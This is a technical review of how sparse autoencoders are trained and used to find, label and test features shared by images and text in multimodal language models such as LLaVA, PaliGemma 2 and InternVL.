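# Sparse autoencoders for multimodal language models: finding, labelling and interpreting features shared by images and text

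## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what changes when the model also sees images?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs to break a model's internal state into features they can inspect one at a time. The method was developed on text-only models. Since about 2024, several groups have applied it to multimodal language models, which take in images as well as text and answer in text; LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL are well-known open examples. For these models, the main question is whether the same feature responds to a dog in a photograph and to the word "dog" in a sentence, and whether such a feature affects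 the model's answers.

### Activations, neurons and directions

Most language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds the result of its computation back to the vector. Each token therefore carries a running total through the network, called the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are called activations. Its weights stay the same across inputs. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the residual stream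 holds accumulated information, whereas the output of one attention or MLP block shows only what that block contributed.

A neuron in the MLP adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activation (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) makes the standard case that neurons, the obvious units to study, do not each stand for one concept. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If each neuron did stand for one concept, there would be little need for SAEs.

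Bricken and colleagues suspect superposition as the cause, a diagnosis that Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, has since disputed. On this hypothesis a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, that is, its own mixture of neurons. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but for very many more at nearly right angles, and the interference between them stays small as long as few concepts are present at once. An activation vector x is then approximately a fixed bias plus a weighted sum of directions:

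x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each dᵢ is a direction and each fᵢ says how strongly concept i is present. For any given token nearly all the fᵢ are zero.

This picture combines two claims, that "features are one-dimensional" and that "features behave mathematically linearly". A July 2024 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, distinguishes them and treats linearity as the more fundamental. Most current methods can adapt with little change if some concepts turn out to need a plane or a larger subspace, but they rest on a false assumption if concepts do not add up linearly at all. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a network is really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

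### The equations

An SAE tries to recover the directions and the weights together, from nothing more than a large collection of activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out both of the common designs. The older one, in slightly simplified notation, is

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the activation of one token. The encoder matrix E turns it into z, a list of feature activations that is usually much longer than x, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The decoder matrix D turns z back into x̂, an approximation of x. Column i of D is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts E, D and the two bias vectors b and c to lower the loss, which is the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. The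 penalty is the sum of all feature activations times a constant λ that the researcher picks, so every active feature increases it.

The newer design drops the penalty and caps the number of active features directly:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is just the reconstruction error. Among multimodal papers, *SAE-V* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses ReLU with an L1 penalty, while *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, with 256 of 131,072 features active for each token.

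In a toy example, the activation is x = (3.8, 3.4, 2) and the dictionary has five features with invented labels. The biases are zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, as Gao and colleagues' encoder does at the start of training. The encoder's value for each feature is then the dot product of x with that feature's direction.

| Feature | Decoder direction | Encoder's reading | After TopK with k = 2 |
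|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "dog" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| 2, "collar" | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 3, "snow" | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 4, "night" | (−1, 0, 0) | −3.8 | 0 |
| 5, "beach" | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −3.64 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). It misses x by (0.8, −0.6, 0), the collar's contribution that TopK discarded, which gives a squared error of 1. The first of the three numbers in x, 3.8, is the sum of 3 from dog and 0.8 from collar, so someone who looked only at that number would find it polysemantic.

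With the L1 design and λ = 2, the loss for this dictionary is lowest when the activations are 4 for dog, 1 for snow and zero for everything else. The same two features remain active, but the penalty reduces both below their true values, and the squared error rises from 1 to 3. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason to prefer TopK.

### Measures of quality, and what they miss

L0 is the average number of features active per token, which is 2 in the toy case. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean activation. If the mean were zero, explained variance for this one token would be 1 − 1/30, or 97%, with the TopK version above and 90% with the L1 version. A larger L0 makes good reconstruction easier, so researchers usually plot the two measures against each other.

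Features can also die, which Gao and colleagues define as not activating in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of features were dead. In a ReLU SAE, a feature dies when no input can raise its activation above zero. Features die more easily in a TopK SAE, because each one has to rank among the k largest activations on at least one input to stay alive. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analyzes the extreme case where the model's average activation is far larger than any variation around it. The same k features are then selected on every token, so with 8,192 features and k = 64, 99.2% of the dictionary is dead. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features. They did this through their choice of starting point for the encoder and an added loss term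 that trains dead features to model the remaining error.

An SAE can score well on these measures and still explain nothing. Gao and colleagues give the example of an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token, which could reconstruct everything perfectly by memorising it. A more demanding test is to feed the reconstruction back into the model in place of the original activation and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The result depends heavily on the scale used to report it. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 recovers 98.2% of the loss if the baseline is a model with the activation set to zero, but GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Lamsiyah and colleagues also caution that the SAE's training loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, so whether the SAE recovers the concepts a network really uses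 has to be tested separately.

### Three ways for an image to enter a language model

The equations apply to any vector, whether it comes from text or an image, so the effect of adding images depends on how the model turns a picture into vectors. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, describes the general architecture as a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder is a network that divides an image into small square patches and produces a vector for each.

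LLaVA has the simplest connector, called the projector. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) took the patch vectors from the image encoder of CLIP, an existing model, and multiplied each by a single learned matrix. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, have the same length as the language model's word vectors and join them in its input sequence. They first trained only the projector, on 595,000 images with captions, and then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. They kept the image encoder frozen in both stages. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the projector as a small MLP instead of a single matrix, but it still converts patch vectors into visual tokens.

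*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) connects the image encoder to the language model with a more elaborate device, the Query Transformer, or Q-Former. It has a fixed set of learned query vectors, which gather information from all the patch vectors through cross-attention, a form of attention in which one set of vectors draws on another. Each query yields one output vector, and a linear projection passes the outputs to a frozen language model. Zhang and colleagues count 32 such visual tokens in InstructBLIP, against 576 base image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT, a later LLaVA model. Unlike LLaVA tokens, Q-Former tokens have no position in a grid of patches, which matters when locating where in a picture a feature is active. Zhang and colleagues left InstructBLIP out of their test of whether features line up with regions of the image.

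The Q-Former also receives the user's instruction, so the visual tokens depend on the text before they reach the language model. In one version, removing the instruction from the Q-Former's input lowered accuracy on the ScienceQA benchmark from 70.4% to 63.4%. But including the instruction makes the visual tokens harder to interpret, because they no longer represent only the image.

Chameleon, the main example of early fusion, has no connector. An image tokenizer converts the picture into tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary, and these join the text tokens in one sequence. Chameleon was trained on such mixed sequences from the beginning, whereas LLaVA adds vision to a language model that has already been trained. Lou and colleagues trained SAEs on both LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Chameleon-7B because the architectures differ so much, though they see both as attempts to build a joint space for image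 and text. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) lists another design alongside projection, in which extra cross-attention modules are placed inside the language model, as in DeepMind's Flamingo. Text tokens attend to the image through those modules, and the image takes up no positions in the sequence.

### Joint embedding models and the modality gap

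Unlike LLaVA, CLIP generates no text. It has one encoder for images and another for captions, and each produces a single vector for its whole input. Researchers loosely call both models "vision-language models", and they are easy to confuse because LLaVA contains CLIP's image encoder. But LLaVA uses a grid of patch vectors from that encoder, whereas SAE studies of CLIP as a joint embedding model usually use the single final vectors, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

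CLIP learns by matching. Given a batch of N images and their N captions, training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. For images matched to captions, the loss is

−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ]

where xᵢ is the vector of image i, yⱼ that of caption j, and τ a temperature that ends up at 0.01 in CLIP. A mirror-image term matches captions to images. One would expect pictures and captions with the same meaning to land in the same place.

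Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy two completely separate regions of the common space. They measured this modality gap as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector, which was 0.82 for 5,000 captioned photographs. For comparison, two vectors at right angles would be 1.41 apart, since all the vectors have length one. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to initialisation, because an untrained encoder's outputs all fall in a narrow cone, the two encoders start with different cones, and training does not bring them together.

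Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, attribute the gap to the loss. They trained two encoders with identical starting weights on two altered views of the same handwritten digits, so that neither the data nor the initialisation could cause a gap. At low temperature, the two sets of vectors overlapped at the start of training and separated immediately afterwards. Every false pair in the loss combines vectors from different encoders, so moving the two sets apart is an easy way to lower the similarity of all false pairs at once. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with some false pairs drawn from within one modality, the gap shrank. The digit experiment shows that a contrastive loss can open a gap on its own, but initialisation may still contribute to the gap in CLIP.

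It is also unclear whether the gap is harmful. Liang and colleagues improved CLIP's performance on some tasks by widening it, while Mager and colleagues got better image classification with a smaller one. Neither explanation for the gap applies directly to LLaVA, because its projector and language model are trained to predict text rather than with CLIP's contrastive loss.

The hope that a single unit might respond to both images and text goes back to 2021, when Goh, Cammarata, Voss and colleagues described "multimodal neurons" in CLIP. One responded to photographs of spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the written word "spider". These neurons were in the image encoder, so they processed the word as a picture of letters.

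### Why images make the problem harder

An SAE in a multimodal language model typically sits at one layer of the language model and takes as input the residual stream of both visual and text tokens. This creates three difficulties: the modalities fuse inside one stream, features shared by both are hard to isolate, and an image patch has no words to name it. Lou and colleagues identify the first two as the obstacles to extending SAEs beyond text.

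Because of fusion, a token's type doesn't reliably indicate what information it contains. In a model like LLaVA, each token can draw on all the tokens before it, so after some layers the final word of a question about a photograph may hold a good deal of information about the photograph. Visual tokens can also hold information from the text. Liu and colleagues placed the first question sometimes before the image and sometimes after it during training, and when the question comes first, the visual tokens can draw on it. Labelling an activation "vision" or "text" is easy, but the label identifies only the type of position the vector came from.

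A cross-modal feature responds to the same concept in images and in text. A feature that is active on both kinds of token is not necessarily cross-modal, since it might respond to dogs in pictures and to the ends of sentences in prose. The training loss does not ensure that features are cross-modal, because it scores each token's reconstruction separately and has no term that compares the modalities. An SAE may therefore learn two separate features for one concept, one for images and one for text (the modality split).

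Features are harder to label from images than from text, because the passages that activate a feature already contain words for describing it. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature that responds to images of dogs, which might represent dogs in general, one breed, or something the dogs are doing. The location of the patch can also mislead. In their LLaVA-style model, they checked whether the visual token that most strongly activated a feature lay on the matching object. It did so in 20% of cases with CLIP as the vision encoder, and in 93% with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. A patch of empty background may therefore activate a "cat" feature when the cat is elsewhere in the picture. Sorting out such cases by hand is hardly feasible, since Zhang and colleagues put the number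 of distinct concepts in these models in the hundreds of thousands.

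## Can features learned from text alone be used to read images?

Features learned from text do respond to images, but how well depends on the layer, the language model, and whether anyone trained the model to make them respond. Several open language models already have text SAEs with labelled features. Reusing these SAEs for images is attractive mostly because training and labelling new ones takes so much compute. Kravets and colleagues estimate that Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, took about 20% as much compute as GPT-3, and that relabelling the features of Gemma-2-2B alone would need about half a million requests to a language model. If a text SAE also worked on visual tokens, researchers could skip both steps and use the labels already written from text passages.

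### Applying a text SAE unchanged

Some early support came from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's proprietary multimodal language model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features and were trained only on text, but some of the features also activated on relevant images. One was a Golden Gate Bridge feature, whose strongest activations in text were nearly all on references to the bridge.

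The evidence was weaker for images than for text. For text, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations of a feature for how well they fitted its proposed meaning, while for images they only showed examples. The test was also fairly easy, because Claude 3 Sonnet could already process images when they collected its text activations, so any merging of the two modalities during its training had already happened. With open models, by contrast, the available text SAE usually comes from a language model that did not yet have a vision encoder.

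Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tested this harder version and reported the results in a forum post that they describe as a work in progress. They took SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on the text model Gemma-2B, and ran them on the visual tokens of a LLaVA model built on Gemma-2B. They used small pictures from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with 100 pictures per class. They discarded features that appeared more than 1,000 times, then listed the features shared by pictures in the same class. The most widely shared feature for three of the classes is shown below, with the number of pictures that shared it.

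| Class | Layer 0 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | Oceanic fauna and their habitats (77) |
| Skyscraper | Real estate listings and office spaces (11) | Buildings and structures (87) |
| Cloud | Possessive pronouns (4) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

The labels at layer 0 are close to random, and those at layer 12 mostly make sense. But 89 of the 100 photographs of clouds also activated a layer-12 feature labelled as cloud computing and infrastructure. This may be because the visual tokens end up close to the word "cloud" in all its senses, so the word's ambiguity carries over to the photographs.

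Chen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to identify an image's class from its SAE features. Its score was close to that of the model's own image encoder, which had a macro F1 of 0.85. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each class, then averages the results across classes. A classifier that used only the token marking the end of the image scored 0.48. These results are good evidence that SAE features preserve information about the image, but weak evidence that their labels are right. A feature can help the classifier if it activates consistently for one class, as the "cloud computing" feature does, whether or not its label is correct.

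In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) ran a better controlled test. They connected CLIP's image encoder to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B-it and trained only a linear projector between them. Because the language model was frozen, multimodal training could not change its features, so the existing Gemma Scope SAEs stayed valid, apart from a small mismatch because they were trained on the version without instruction tuning. The resulting model is usable. It reached 72.6% accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model correctly states which objects are in a picture, compared with 69.2% for the first 7B LLaVA. It was much weaker than LLaVA-1.5, whose language model was also tuned, scoring 39.6% against 62.0% on GQA, a set of multi-step questions about photographs.

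At every layer, Venhoff and colleagues measured three things on the visual tokens:

- the error of the text SAE's reconstruction;
- the share of the dictionary's features that were active;
- whether the labels fitted the picture. For this they dropped features that activated on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the original text data, took the three most strongly activated of those left, and asked GPT-4o whether any of the three labels strongly matched something in the image.

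For comparison, they gave the language model the same kind of information in words by putting the correct answer before the question. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the visual tokens had high reconstruction error and activated too many features, and the labels rarely fit.

Gemma Scope has a separate SAE for each layer, so Venhoff and colleagues could look for text features in early layers too, and they found that the features matched image representations poorly there. An older tool, the logit lens, could not have shown whether concepts really emerge late. It multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's output matrix to find the closest words, which works only in layers where vectors already resemble outputs. A concept that it detects only in late layers may have been present earlier in another form.

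Visual information can still be present when it matches the text dictionary poorly. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, from October 2026, describes adapters of about 50 million parameters that give vision to frozen text-only models of up to 743 billion parameters. It reports that the adapter's output enters the language model nearly at right angles to the text tokens and merges with them over successive layers, much as in the small Gemma model. Yet the output is readable from the first layers in coordinates derived from gradients. The early layers therefore probably contain the visual information in a form that a text SAE has no features for.

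### Training the projector to fit the text SAE

Kravets and colleagues set out to remove the delay. Their method, VISTA (Visual Interpretability via SAE Transfer Alignment), uses nearly the same setup and training data as Venhoff and colleagues, again with only the projector trainable. They changed the loss:

L = L_CE + (1/|M|) Σₗ ‖SAEₗ(vₗ) − vₗ‖²

L_CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct next word. In the second term, vₗ is the visual tokens at layer l of the language model, and SAEₗ(vₗ) is their reconstruction by the text SAE for that layer. The sum runs over a chosen set M of layers; Kravets and colleagues used the first five. The language model and the SAEs stay fixed, so the projector can lower the second term only by producing vectors that text features can reconstruct.

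The added term does not constrain which text features the visual tokens activate. If a picture of a dog produced the same activations as the word "teapot", the reconstruction error could still be close to zero. Only the cross-entropy term links the visual tokens to the right content, because it requires the model to describe the dog correctly. A fall in reconstruction error under VISTA is therefore unsurprising, and it is more interesting to check whether the feature labels fit the images.

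Kravets and colleagues measure this with the matching rate, adopted from Venhoff and colleagues' label check. A layer's matching rate is the share of images for which a judge model confirms that at least one of the top three labels describes something visible. The labels come from Neuronpedia, a public site for SAE features. The measure is lenient, since an image of a dog on a beach with the top labels "dogs", "legal contracts" and "programming errors" would count as a full match, and a broad label can fit many pictures. Comparing the rates of two models, one trained with the SAE term and one without, is more informative than either rate alone.

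With DINOv2 as the vision encoder and Gemma-2-2B-it as the language model, the SAE term roughly tripled the matching rate on average across layers. Kravets and colleagues also tested the method on 500 sketches, paintings, clip-art images and infographics, which are rare in the mostly photographic training data. The matching rate was 0.58 on these, compared with 0.63 on images like those in training, so the projector is unlikely to have just memorised which photographs go with which text features.

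Visual tokens do not always come to resemble text features on their own. Without the SAE term, Kravets and colleagues saw the late alignment again in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, but not in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, where visual tokens activated too many features and had high reconstruction error and a low matching rate at every depth. With the SAE term, LLaMA's visual tokens fitted the text dictionary from the first layer. The two model families use SAEs from different suites (Gemma Scope and LLaMA Scope), so the dictionaries may account for part of the difference.

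With DINOv2 and no SAE term, the LLaMA model answered 41.0% of GQA questions correctly, not far below the 43.5% of the Gemma-2-2B model, whose visual tokens do align in late layers. A language model can evidently use visual tokens that cannot be interpreted with its text SAE. In an audit, therefore, if a text feature does not activate on an image, that is poor evidence that the model failed to detect the concept.

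#### Where in the picture a feature activates

Kravets and colleagues measured the wide gap between CLIP and DINOv2 in placing features on the right object using 380 images from COCO, which marks each object with a bounding box. They kept only features whose labels named an object in the image, and counted a hit when the visual token where the feature activated most strongly fell inside that object's box. They also tested I-JEPA, an encoder trained to predict the representations of missing parts of an image. The table gives the localization accuracy and the GQA scores of models trained without and with the SAE term.

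| Vision encoder | Language model | Localization accuracy | GQA without SAE term (%) | GQA with SAE term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Gemma-2-2B | 0.201 | 42.95 | 41.00 |
| CLIP | Gemma-2-9B | 0.642 | 49.62 | 44.16 |
| CLIP | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.261 | 41.31 | 44.47 |
| I-JEPA | Gemma-2-2B | 0.702 | 40.46 | 39.20 |
| I-JEPA | Gemma-2-9B | 0.717 | 44.85 | 42.44 |
| I-JEPA | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.770 | 39.64 | 44.46 |
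| DINOv2 | Gemma-2-2B | 0.927 | 43.50 | 42.10 |
| DINOv2 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.918 | 47.43 | 47.27 |
| DINOv2 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.913 | 41.03 | 51.61 |

Kravets and colleagues explain the ranking by how each encoder was trained. CLIP's training rewards a good summary of the whole image, so it does little to preserve local detail in the patch vectors. DINOv2's training makes each patch vector encode what is in that patch. This explanation is plausible, but the encoder alone can't explain why CLIP's accuracy triples when Gemma-2-9B replaces Gemma-2-2B. The accuracy also covers only features that had already passed the label check, so it measures how often a correctly named object is also correctly located and leaves out images where no label fitted.

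#### Does VISTA explain an ordinary model?

VISTA mostly builds a more readable model rather than explaining an existing one. Its projector differs from the one that ordinary training would have produced, so its visual tokens differ too. Training a VISTA model therefore can't explain why a particular downloaded LLaVA model made a mistake, because the new model may not make the same mistake, or may make it for another reason. The localization figures have the same limit because they come from models trained with the SAE term.

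VISTA shows that visual tokens can be made readable without much loss of performance. On Gemma-2-2B, the added term slightly lowered most scores, though with DINOv2 the POPE F1 score and results on LLaVA-Bench, a test of instruction following, improved a little. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, it improved most scores for all three encoders. On Gemma-2-9B, the effect depended on the encoder, and scores with CLIP fell on almost every benchmark. On Gemma-2-2B with DINOv2, constraining more layers raised the matching rate up to a point, but constraining all 26 lowered it in the last layers. Constraining five layers gave benchmark results closest to those of the unconstrained model.

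This may be worthwhile for somebody designing a new model. Training the projector took about 200 GPU hours with the smaller language models and 290 with the larger ones, and Kravets and colleagues could then edit single objects in the model's description by adding or subtracting text features on the matching patches. *SAVERA* (November 2026) also builds the connection into training, by aligning adapted visual tokens with caption text through a shared sparse encoder. But the models in these VISTA experiments are weaker than LLaVA-1.5, and their language models were never trained on images. In most multimodal language models in use, the developers tuned the language model as well.

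### Comparing features before and after multimodal training

When multimodal training changes the language model, an old text SAE may no longer fit. Stage-wise model diffing updates the SAE along with the model and examines which features had to change. Bricken and colleagues introduced the technique for text models in 2024. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) applied it to LLaVA-MORE, which joins CLIP's image encoder to LLaMA-3.1-8B.

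1. They started from LLaMA Scope, a set of text SAEs for the language model as it was before it had any vision. Over all 32 layers it has about a million features.
2. They ran LLaVA-MORE on 50,000 pairs of images and questions from VQAv2, a general dataset of questions about pictures, and continued training the SAEs on the activations. Since training began from the old dictionary, feature 500 of the new one should still be a version of the old feature 500.
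3. For each feature f they computed the cosine similarity between its old and new decoder directions, c_f = cos(d_f^old, d_f^new). A value of 1 means that the direction has not moved, and 0 means that it has turned by a right angle. They kept the 25% of features with the lowest values.
4. From these they kept only features with enough "visual energy", defined as the mean squared activation while the model answers questions about images. They call what remains the adapted features.
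5. To find features for one skill, they compared how often each adapted feature was active on questions about spatial relations and on general questions.
6. They replaced the questions with neutral requests such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image." A feature that stopped activating had probably been responding to a word in the question, so they discarded it.

Step 2 can use text tokens, visual tokens or both, and Naghashyar and colleagues tried all three. The SAEs trained on text tokens alone left 0.5% of the variance unexplained on average, compared with 3.7% for visual tokens alone and 3.2% for both. SAEs trained on both from random initialization left 5.0%. More important for the comparison, training on visual tokens rotated the early layers' dictionaries so much that old and new features with the same number might no longer correspond. Naghashyar and colleagues therefore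 used the SAEs trained on text tokens alone. These tokens come after the image in the sequence, so attention can pass information from the image to them.

Naghashyar and colleagues measured "visual energy" at text tokens, although the term suggests activation on parts of an image. Their adapted features are therefore ones that changed in the model's processing of the words of a question about a picture. This measurement doesn't show whether those features also respond to the visual tokens.

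#### How many features changed

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) turned the procedure into a general method called MMDiff and added two models. PaliGemma 2 pairs the image encoder SigLIP with Gemma-2-2B, and InternVL3.5-2B pairs the image encoder InternViT with Qwen3-1.7B.

| Multimodal language model | All features | Adapted features | Spatial features |
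|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | about 1,024,000 | about 51,000 (5%) | 711 |
| PaliGemma 2 | about 416,000 | about 85,000 (20%) | about 1,400 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | about 918,000 | about 123,000 (13%) | about 2,800 |

The last figure is an extrapolation from a sample. Batra and colleagues ran the neutral requests on 400 of the 28,955 candidates that remained in InternVL3.5 after the comparison of questions.

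Step 3 always selects the most rotated quarter of the features, whether training has rotated them a lot or hardly at all. The shares in the middle column therefore can't exceed 25% for any model, and they don't measure how much of the language model was changed by vision. The differences between models depend heavily on how many features pass the visual-energy test.

In PaliGemma 2, the least rotated feature in that quarter had a cosine similarity of 0.881 with its old direction, a turn of less than 30 degrees. When Batra and colleagues retrained the SAEs of eight layers with another random seed and data order, about 16% of the features had a similarity below 0.9 between the two runs. Some of the rotation in the 20% may therefore be noise from training. The ten spatial features they study most closely are much more stable, with an average similarity of 0.98 between runs. The technology outlet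 科技行者 reported a separate check in *给多模态大模型做一次"脑部CT"* (2026), which matched every feature in PaliGemma 2's old and new dictionaries. In that check, 96.41% of the features were classed as unchanged by vision, 3.36% as rotated in place and 0.23% as new, and none had moved to a different number.

Even if the rotation is real, vision may not have caused it. The old SAEs were trained on general text in a text-only model, and the new ones on short questions in a multimodal model, so both the model and the data changed. Training the old SAEs further on the same questions in the text-only model first would separate the two causes. When Batra and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed the image, the mean activation of the selected features fell in every domain they tested. This shows that the image affects these features, but it doesn't show what rotated their directions.

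#### What the changed features encode

Most of the adapted features in LLaVA-MORE lie in the middle layers. Many of the spatial features have clear labels, such as "above", "left of", "behind" or "facing". Naghashyar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe a feature from the images and questions that activated it most strongly, then tested the description on other examples. The description of the facing-direction feature had an F1 score of 0.8. The two studies also found features for reading text in images. In PaliGemma 2, Batra and colleagues found 1,061 candidate features that were more active on unsafe requests, using a benchmark where the harmful intent becomes clear only from the image.

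To study how information from the image reaches these features, Naghashyar and colleagues also replaced the visual tokens with an average token. They then used gradients to estimate which attention heads, the parallel parts of each attention layer that gather information from other tokens, the change affected most. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for much of the effect. One head in layer 13 was identified for several features and, on questions about one thing being on top of another, attended to the relevant part of the picture.

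Batra and colleagues tested whether a feature affects the model's answers by removing its decoder direction v from the activations at every layer, but only at text tokens. They replaced each activation y with y − (y·v)v. For the most affected spatial features, accuracy on yes-or-no questions about spatial relations fell by an average of 10.1 points in LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 in PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 in InternVL3.5. Accuracy on general questions changed by no more than 1.5 points.

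These averages probably overstate the effect of a typical spatial feature, because they cover the features with the largest drops. Some of the test sets are also small. The one for "across from" in LLaVA-MORE has 94 questions, so its drop of 13.3 points is about a dozen answers. Ranking matters in the safety results too, where removing the top feature in each category lowered the rate of successful attacks by 17 to 28 points, compared with an average of 9.7 points over all 1,061 candidates. Some of those removals made the model produce collapsed output instead of making it refuse.

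A comparison of selection rules gives better support for the diffing step. When Batra and colleagues picked PaliGemma 2 features only by how much more often they were active on spatial questions, removing them lowered scores by 15.1 points on spatial questions and 25.9 on general ones. The drops were 12.3 and 0.1 points for features that passed every step, and 0.5 and 0.2 for randomly chosen features. Looking for features that had rotated therefore helped to exclude directions the model uses for all kinds of questions.

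Batra and colleagues also removed the same ten directions from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2, which already had its vision encoder and projector but had not gone through the final instruction tuning. Accuracy fell by about 3 points on average, compared with 12 in the finished model. For "right side of", the drop was 2.1 points in the earlier version and 30.6 in the finished one, while for "ahead of" it was 10.3 in both. They conclude that the model acquired most of these spatial features during multimodal fine-tuning. Another possible explanation is that the earlier version was already worse at these questions and so had less accuracy to lose. Because the earlier version could already process images, the comparison tests the effect of instruction tuning and can't show how a text-only Gemma would have behaved.

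The SAE features contributed less to steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output. Batra and colleagues first used the difference between average activations on correct and incorrect descriptions, a standard direction that needs no SAE. Adding it at one layer of the earlier PaliGemma 2 raised spatial accuracy by 9.0 points. The gain rose to 10.8 points when they added such directions at several layers where the spatial features lie, and to 12.6 points when they also included a feature's decoder direction.

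Batra and colleagues also trained an SAE on LLaVA-MORE from scratch, using the same data and settings as the one that started from a text dictionary. Its ten most "spatial" features all lay in one early layer and were active on every spatial example, and removing them did not change spatial accuracy. They take this as a sign that diffing is necessary. But without an old dictionary to compare against, they could choose features only by how often they were active, and that rule had already picked badly from the dictionary that started from text. The SAE trained from scratch may well contain good spatial features that the rule missed. It was also trained on only 50,000 image-question pairs, so its results are weak evidence about multimodal SAEs in general. Lou and colleagues compared multimodal and text-trained SAEs more directly in *SAE-V*.

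## How is an SAE trained on mixed image and text activations?

Training an SAE on images and text uses the same equations as training one on text alone. The SAE learns to reconstruct the activations of both visual and text tokens, while the multimodal model's weights stay frozen. Studies differ in the layer they use, the training data, the dictionary size, the sparsity and the relative weight of the two modalities.

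Zhang and colleagues attached a TopK SAE to layer 25 of 32 in LLaVA-NeXT-8B. The SAE has 131,072 features, of which 256 are active per token. They trained it on the roughly 779,000 samples that LLaVA-NeXT's developers had used for fine-tuning. Their loss is the reconstruction error plus Gao and colleagues' term for dead features.

### Model and layer

Layer 25 is later than most. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, which introduces MA-SAE, uses the exact midpoint of each model, on the grounds that middle layers have richer semantic content than the first or last ones. Zhang and colleagues' own comparison favours late layers. They trained further SAEs at layers 8, 25 and 32, examined 100 features, and measured how much the part of the image where a feature was active overlapped with the thing its label named. The overlap was 0.30, 0.31 and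 0.40 respectively.

But a feature that is easy to label may be in a layer where it has little effect on the model's answer. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, set all visual tokens in LLaVA-NeXT-7B to zero at one layer at a time. Doing this in early layers ruined the model's descriptions, while doing it after layer 12 barely affected their coherence. A coherent description can still be wrong, but they also found that adding another object's direction to the visual tokens changed the descriptions less in later layers. If LLaVA-NeXT-8B behaves the same way, much of the visual information has already moved to the text tokens by layer 25, and an SAE feature on a visual token there may have little influence on the answer.

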